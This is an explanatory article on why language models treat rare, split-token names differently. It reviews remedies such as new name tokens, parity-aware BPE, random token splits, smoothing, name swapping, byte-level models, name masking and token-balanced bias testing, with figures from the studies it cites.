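| Strings on either side of the cutoff | Whether the string has its own token | Splitting from the other two, near the cutoff |
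| One name, split at run time | The tokens the model receives | The form of the input from everything the model has learned |
| Same text, different tokenisers | Tokens, and somewhat the amount of text | Splitting from the other two |
| Same tokeniser, different text | Corpus frequency and what the text says | Splitting from the other two |
| Two equally frequent names exchanged in the text | What the text says | Social meaning from the other two |

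## What could reduce the effect

Most remedies address only one of the three explanations, so a developer who picks the wrong one may spend a lot of money without reducing the effect. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on words other than rare names. The table lists the remedies that change the model itself.

| Remedy | Explanation it addresses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Giving words their own tokens | Splitting | Rare pronouns |
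| Fairer merge rules | Splitting | Languages |
| Random splits during training | Splitting | Translation, word puzzles, general questions |
| Smoothing | Rarity | Grammar of ordinary words |
| Swapping names in the training data | Rarity and social meaning | First names |
| Training for consistent answers | All three | First names, for gender stereotypes |
| Reading letters or bytes | Splitting | Ordinary words and text |

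### Giving names their own tokens

The most direct remedy for splitting is to add names to the vocabulary. The closest test of this used the pronoun *xe*, which some non-binary people use. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia, a family of small open models whose tokeniser keeps *him* and *her* whole but splits forms of *xe*, such as *xem* into *x* and *em*, and *xir* into *x* and *ir*.

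Each test item gave a person's pronouns and then left a gap, as in "the fan asked ___ for an autograph". The researchers checked which pronoun each model gave the highest probability. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, was right 96.8% of the time for *he*, 71.6% for *she* and 0.7% for *xe*.

The researchers then replaced between 10% and 50% of the pronouns in 462,345 Wikipedia biographies with forms of *xe* and trained the model further on this text. One version kept the original tokens, and the other had new tokens for the forms of *xe*. They also compared training the whole model with training only its embeddings. The table shows how often the model chose *xe* correctly.

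| Share of pronouns replaced | Whole model, original tokens | Whole model, new tokens | Embeddings only, original tokens | Embeddings only, new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 37.8% | 16.8% | 53.6% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 36.0% | 18.1% | 48.0% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 32.4% | 18.5% | 45.5% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 48.4% |
| 50% | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.5% | 58.4% |

The abstract reports an improvement from 14.1% to 58.4%, but this reflects both the new tokens and the switch to training only the embeddings. With the same amount of *xe* in the text and the same kind of training, the new tokens added 13 to 40 percentage points. The models with and without the new tokens learned from the same biographies, so the difference is hard to explain by the rarity of *xe* or the content of the text.

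Part of the gain may come from how the test works. It scores the model by which pronoun has the highest probability, and Lesci and colleagues found that a string tends to become more probable when it has its own token. But the new tokens also improved the model's grammar. In a test using sentences with a misplaced word before the pronoun, such as *the* or *these*, the model ranked one of them above the correct sentence 89% of the time with the original tokens and 27% with the new ones (after training the whole model on the 10% version).

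In the model with the best result for *xe* (58.4%), accuracy fell to 77.5% for *he* and 58.2% for *she*. Most of that loss came from training only the embeddings, since the same training with the original tokens also lowered accuracy, to 83.4% for *he* and 65.1% for *she*. Training the whole model with the new tokens gave a smaller gain for *xe* but left accuracy at 96.0% for *he* and 88.9% for *she*.

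I would not expect gains this large for first names.

Even at the 10% level, the model was trained on tens of thousands of examples of *xe*, so the pronoun was no longer rare. A name like *Emilee* would still be rare after getting its own token, and the token could be under-trained. The model also had to produce the pronoun, whereas a model that rates an applicant receives the name in the prompt.

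The further training took only 0.65 to 1.7 GPU hours per model, but it involved only a handful of new tokens. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, with separate tables for input and output, 10,000 added names would take about 82 million parameters, or 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The half a million names that Nayeem and Rafiei collected would take about 4 billion, half the size of the model. Someone would also have to choose the names, and a list of the most common ones would mostly help groups whose names tokenisers already keep whole.

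### Fairer merge rules

A developer could instead change how the tokeniser chooses its merges. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, did this for languages. Ordinary BPE favours languages with a lot of text. Their version calculates a compression rate for each language before every merge:

compression rate = amount of text / number of tokens

The researchers use the same sentences translated into every language to make the amounts comparable. The program finds the language with the lowest rate, then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text wherever the pair occurs in any language.

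With 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this method nearly equalised the number of tokens each language needs. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all languages need the same number, fell from .064 to .007, and overall compression hardly changed. The researchers tested models with a compromise version, which chooses the first half of the merges in the ordinary way and has a Gini coefficient of .015. Models with 3 billion parameters did slightly better with it in 14 of 22 languages and slightly worse in 6, but most of these differences were within the margin of error.

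The same rule could work with groups of names in place of languages, but probably less efficiently. One merge in Bengali can shorten thousands of words, while the merge that completes *Latisha* shortens only that name. The rule would need many merges to slightly lower a group's average number of tokens per name, and many of the resulting tokens would be rare. It also couldn't help names that most tokenisers divide at punctuation, such as *D'Andre*.

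### Random splits during training

Another approach keeps the vocabulary unchanged and trains the model on several splits of the same word. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) does this by making the tokeniser skip merges at random. Before each merge, the tokeniser drops each possible merge with a fixed probability, usually 10%, and it stops when none is left. After training, it goes back to its normal splits.

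With the six merges from the earlier example, *emily* has only one possible merge at each step. The program would keep it whole 66% of the time and otherwise stop at *emil·y* (7%), *emi·l·y* (8%), *em·i·l·y* (9%) or five separate letters (10%). In a full-sized vocabulary, a word usually has several possible merges at once, so dropping one often leads to a different split rather than ending the merging.

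This gives the model more practice with pieces and with combining them. It does not add sentences about people called Emilee, so it addresses splitting but not rarity.

Provilkov and colleagues tested the method on translation, where it raised scores by about 0.5 to 2.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The benefit shrank with more training text. With 16 million pairs of sentences, random splits in both languages lowered the score from 34.4 to 33.7, while random splits in only the source language raised it to 34.8. A chatbot's model learns to read and write from the same text, so its developers cannot as easily limit random splits to the text it reads. Training also takes more computation, because random splitting produces about 25% more tokens.

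Later versions of random splitting look more promising for language models. *StochasTok* (2025) randomly breaks some of the normal tokens into two. Models trained this way solved puzzles about the letters in words almost perfectly, with no loss on standard benchmarks. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), Steger, Li and colleagues found that random splits cut the accuracy of a normally trained Llama model with about 1 billion parameters by 29.8% on such puzzles. After fine-tuning with random splits, the model's accuracy stayed nearly constant however finely the text was split.

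Steger and colleagues also reduced the effect without changing a model's parameters, by starting the prompt with ten solved examples that were randomly split into tokens. They tested a larger Llama model on Social IQa, the set of questions that An and Rudinger used in their work on names. Randomly splitting the questions lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 47.2% without the examples, but only from 53.0% to 51.1% with them.

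None of these experiments tested whether a model treats people with split names more equally. But a model trained on random splits would help test this, because a researcher could split *Emily* at run time without giving the model an unfamiliar input.

### Smoothing

Smoothing is a remedy for rarity. When a model learns to predict the next token, the training target is normally 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, give some of that target to tokens with a similar grammatical role. If j is the correct token, the target for each token i is

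tᵢ = 1 − α if i = j, and otherwise α × s(i, j) / (sum of s(k, j) over all tokens k)

Here s measures how similarly two tokens are distributed over 12 parts of speech. With α = .5, when the next word is *table*, half of the target goes to *table* and most of the rest is spread over other nouns. Each common noun in the training text therefore also trains the model a little on rare nouns.

The researchers measured the effect with pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. They compared a model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence had the more frequent words with its accuracy when that sentence had the rarer ones. The difference was 9.8 percentage points for a small model trained normally and −0.2 with α = .5. Spreading the same share evenly over all tokens, a much simpler method, reduced it to 2.7. Overall accuracy on the grammar test rose from 71.4% to 72.1%, but accuracy on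 one test of logical inference fell from 69.6% to 67.2%.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues suspect that smoothing might reduce name bias, but they did not test it. It may not help much, because the 12 parts of speech put names and common nouns in one category, so training on *table* would update a rare name as much as training on *Emily* would. Another problem is that smoothing helps rare tokens, whereas a split name can be a rare combination of common tokens. *Emi* and *lee*, for example, may both already be frequent enough not to need smoothing. Smoothing would make more sense if names were also given new tokens of their own, because those tokens would be rare.

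### Changing the data or the training goal

Developers can also make rare names more frequent in the training text. Collecting more text about people with these names would make the names less rare, but it would also bring in any prejudice the text contains. Replacing common names with rare ones in existing text avoids this, because *Emilee* then appears in sentences people wrote about Emilys. But if developers replaced names throughout the original training text, the model would also learn wrong names for real people, such as Emilee Dickinson for the poet Emily Dickinson.

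More examples do not always help. When *xe* kept its original tokens, raising its share of the pronouns from 10% to 50% left accuracy at about 14%. The pronoun was already common in that text at 10%, so the result provides little evidence about a name that occurs only a few dozen times. When An and Rudinger retrained on swapped names, the differences they measured did not disappear either.

Another option is to train the model directly to give the same answer whatever the name. In one study, An fine-tuned language models to make consistent predictions for slightly different prompts with the same meaning, and tested this on guessing people's occupations from their biographies. The training reduced gender stereotypes and preserved the models' ability to answer questions, but results on other fairness tests were mixed.

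With this approach, a developer can penalise a model for treating Emily and Emilee differently without knowing why it does so. Developers could easily build training pairs from single-token and split names. The mixed results suggest that the benefit may not extend far beyond the tasks used in training.

### Models that read letters or bytes

A model that reads bytes instead of subword tokens always receives *Emily* as five units and *Emilee* as six. ByT5 reads bytes, and CANINE, a similar model, reads characters. Such models are still a minority. In April 2026, Steger and colleagues described subword tokenisation as a standard component of language models, and all 12 tokenisers in Nayeem and Rafiei's study use it.

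The main obstacle to using byte-level models is the computation they need. English text has roughly four characters per token, so a byte-level model processes a sequence about four times as long, and standard attention compares every position with the others. Some newer models therefore group bytes before most of the processing, for example by starting a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. This could bring back uneven splitting, because the letters of a familiar name are easier to predict and would probably form fewer groups.

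A model that reads bytes still gets few examples of a rare name like *Emilee*, although it may learn something from *Emily* because the two share their first four letters. The words that BERT splits, which are mostly rare, were unusually similar to one another even in CharacterBERT.

Foroutan and colleagues disagree with the claim that character- and byte-level representations are inherently fair. They note that the evidence for it partly reflects more random performance, which they do not count as fairness. Equal performance across names does not solve the problem if the model handles all of them badly.

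### Hiding the name

An employer who screens résumés with a language model can replace each name with "the applicant" before the model receives the text. This deals with all three explanations and requires no retraining. In an experiment like Wilson and Caliskan's, where two résumés differ only in the name, the replacement would make them identical.

Even with the name removed, a real application can indicate a person's sex or background through pronouns, schools, clubs and languages, and the email address often includes the name. Removing names automatically also depends on software that can recognise them. Ovalle and colleagues cite research in which splitting words made it harder for models to identify named entities, so such software may miss the rare names that most need hiding.

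Hiding names in a chatbot is often impractical because a user may want to sign a letter or address a message to a friend. According to Nayeem and Rafiei, names are also among the most common information that chatbots keep in memory. A system could still hide the name for one step, such as scoring an application, and restore it afterwards.

### Checking the tokens in tests of bias

The easiest change is to research methods. Nayeem and Rafiei propose that researchers who test a model with names should first check how its tokeniser splits each one. The researchers can then give each group the same proportion of split names, or report results for single-token and split names separately.

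Suppose a model gives people with single-token names an average score of .70 and people with split names .60, whatever their race. A test with 40 single-token and 10 split White names, and 15 single-token and 35 split Black names, would find averages of .68 for White names and .63 for Black names. Reporting the scores separately for single-token and split names would show no racial gap in either group. Rarity, rather than splitting, could still explain the difference between the two groups.

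A third option is to correct the measurement without changing the model, by estimating the gap between single-token and split names on one set of names and subtracting it from the results for another. In the middle layers of the three main models, this reduced the average gap from .131 to .004 for the fellowship task and from .051 to .014 for lending.

Checking how names are split takes almost no time, but researchers have to repeat it for every tokeniser. When Nayeem and Rafiei extended their study to eight models, only 47 of the 100 test pairs still had one single-token name and one split name in every model. Balancing names by token count can also leave very few to test. Of the 879 Black women's names in their comparison of groups, about 12 were single tokens in all 12 tokenisers, and such common names may not represent the rest.

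Whether to adjust for splitting depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know why a model favours one group should adjust for it. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring system disadvantages Black applicants should also report the unadjusted gap, because applicants with split names receive lower scores whatever the cause.
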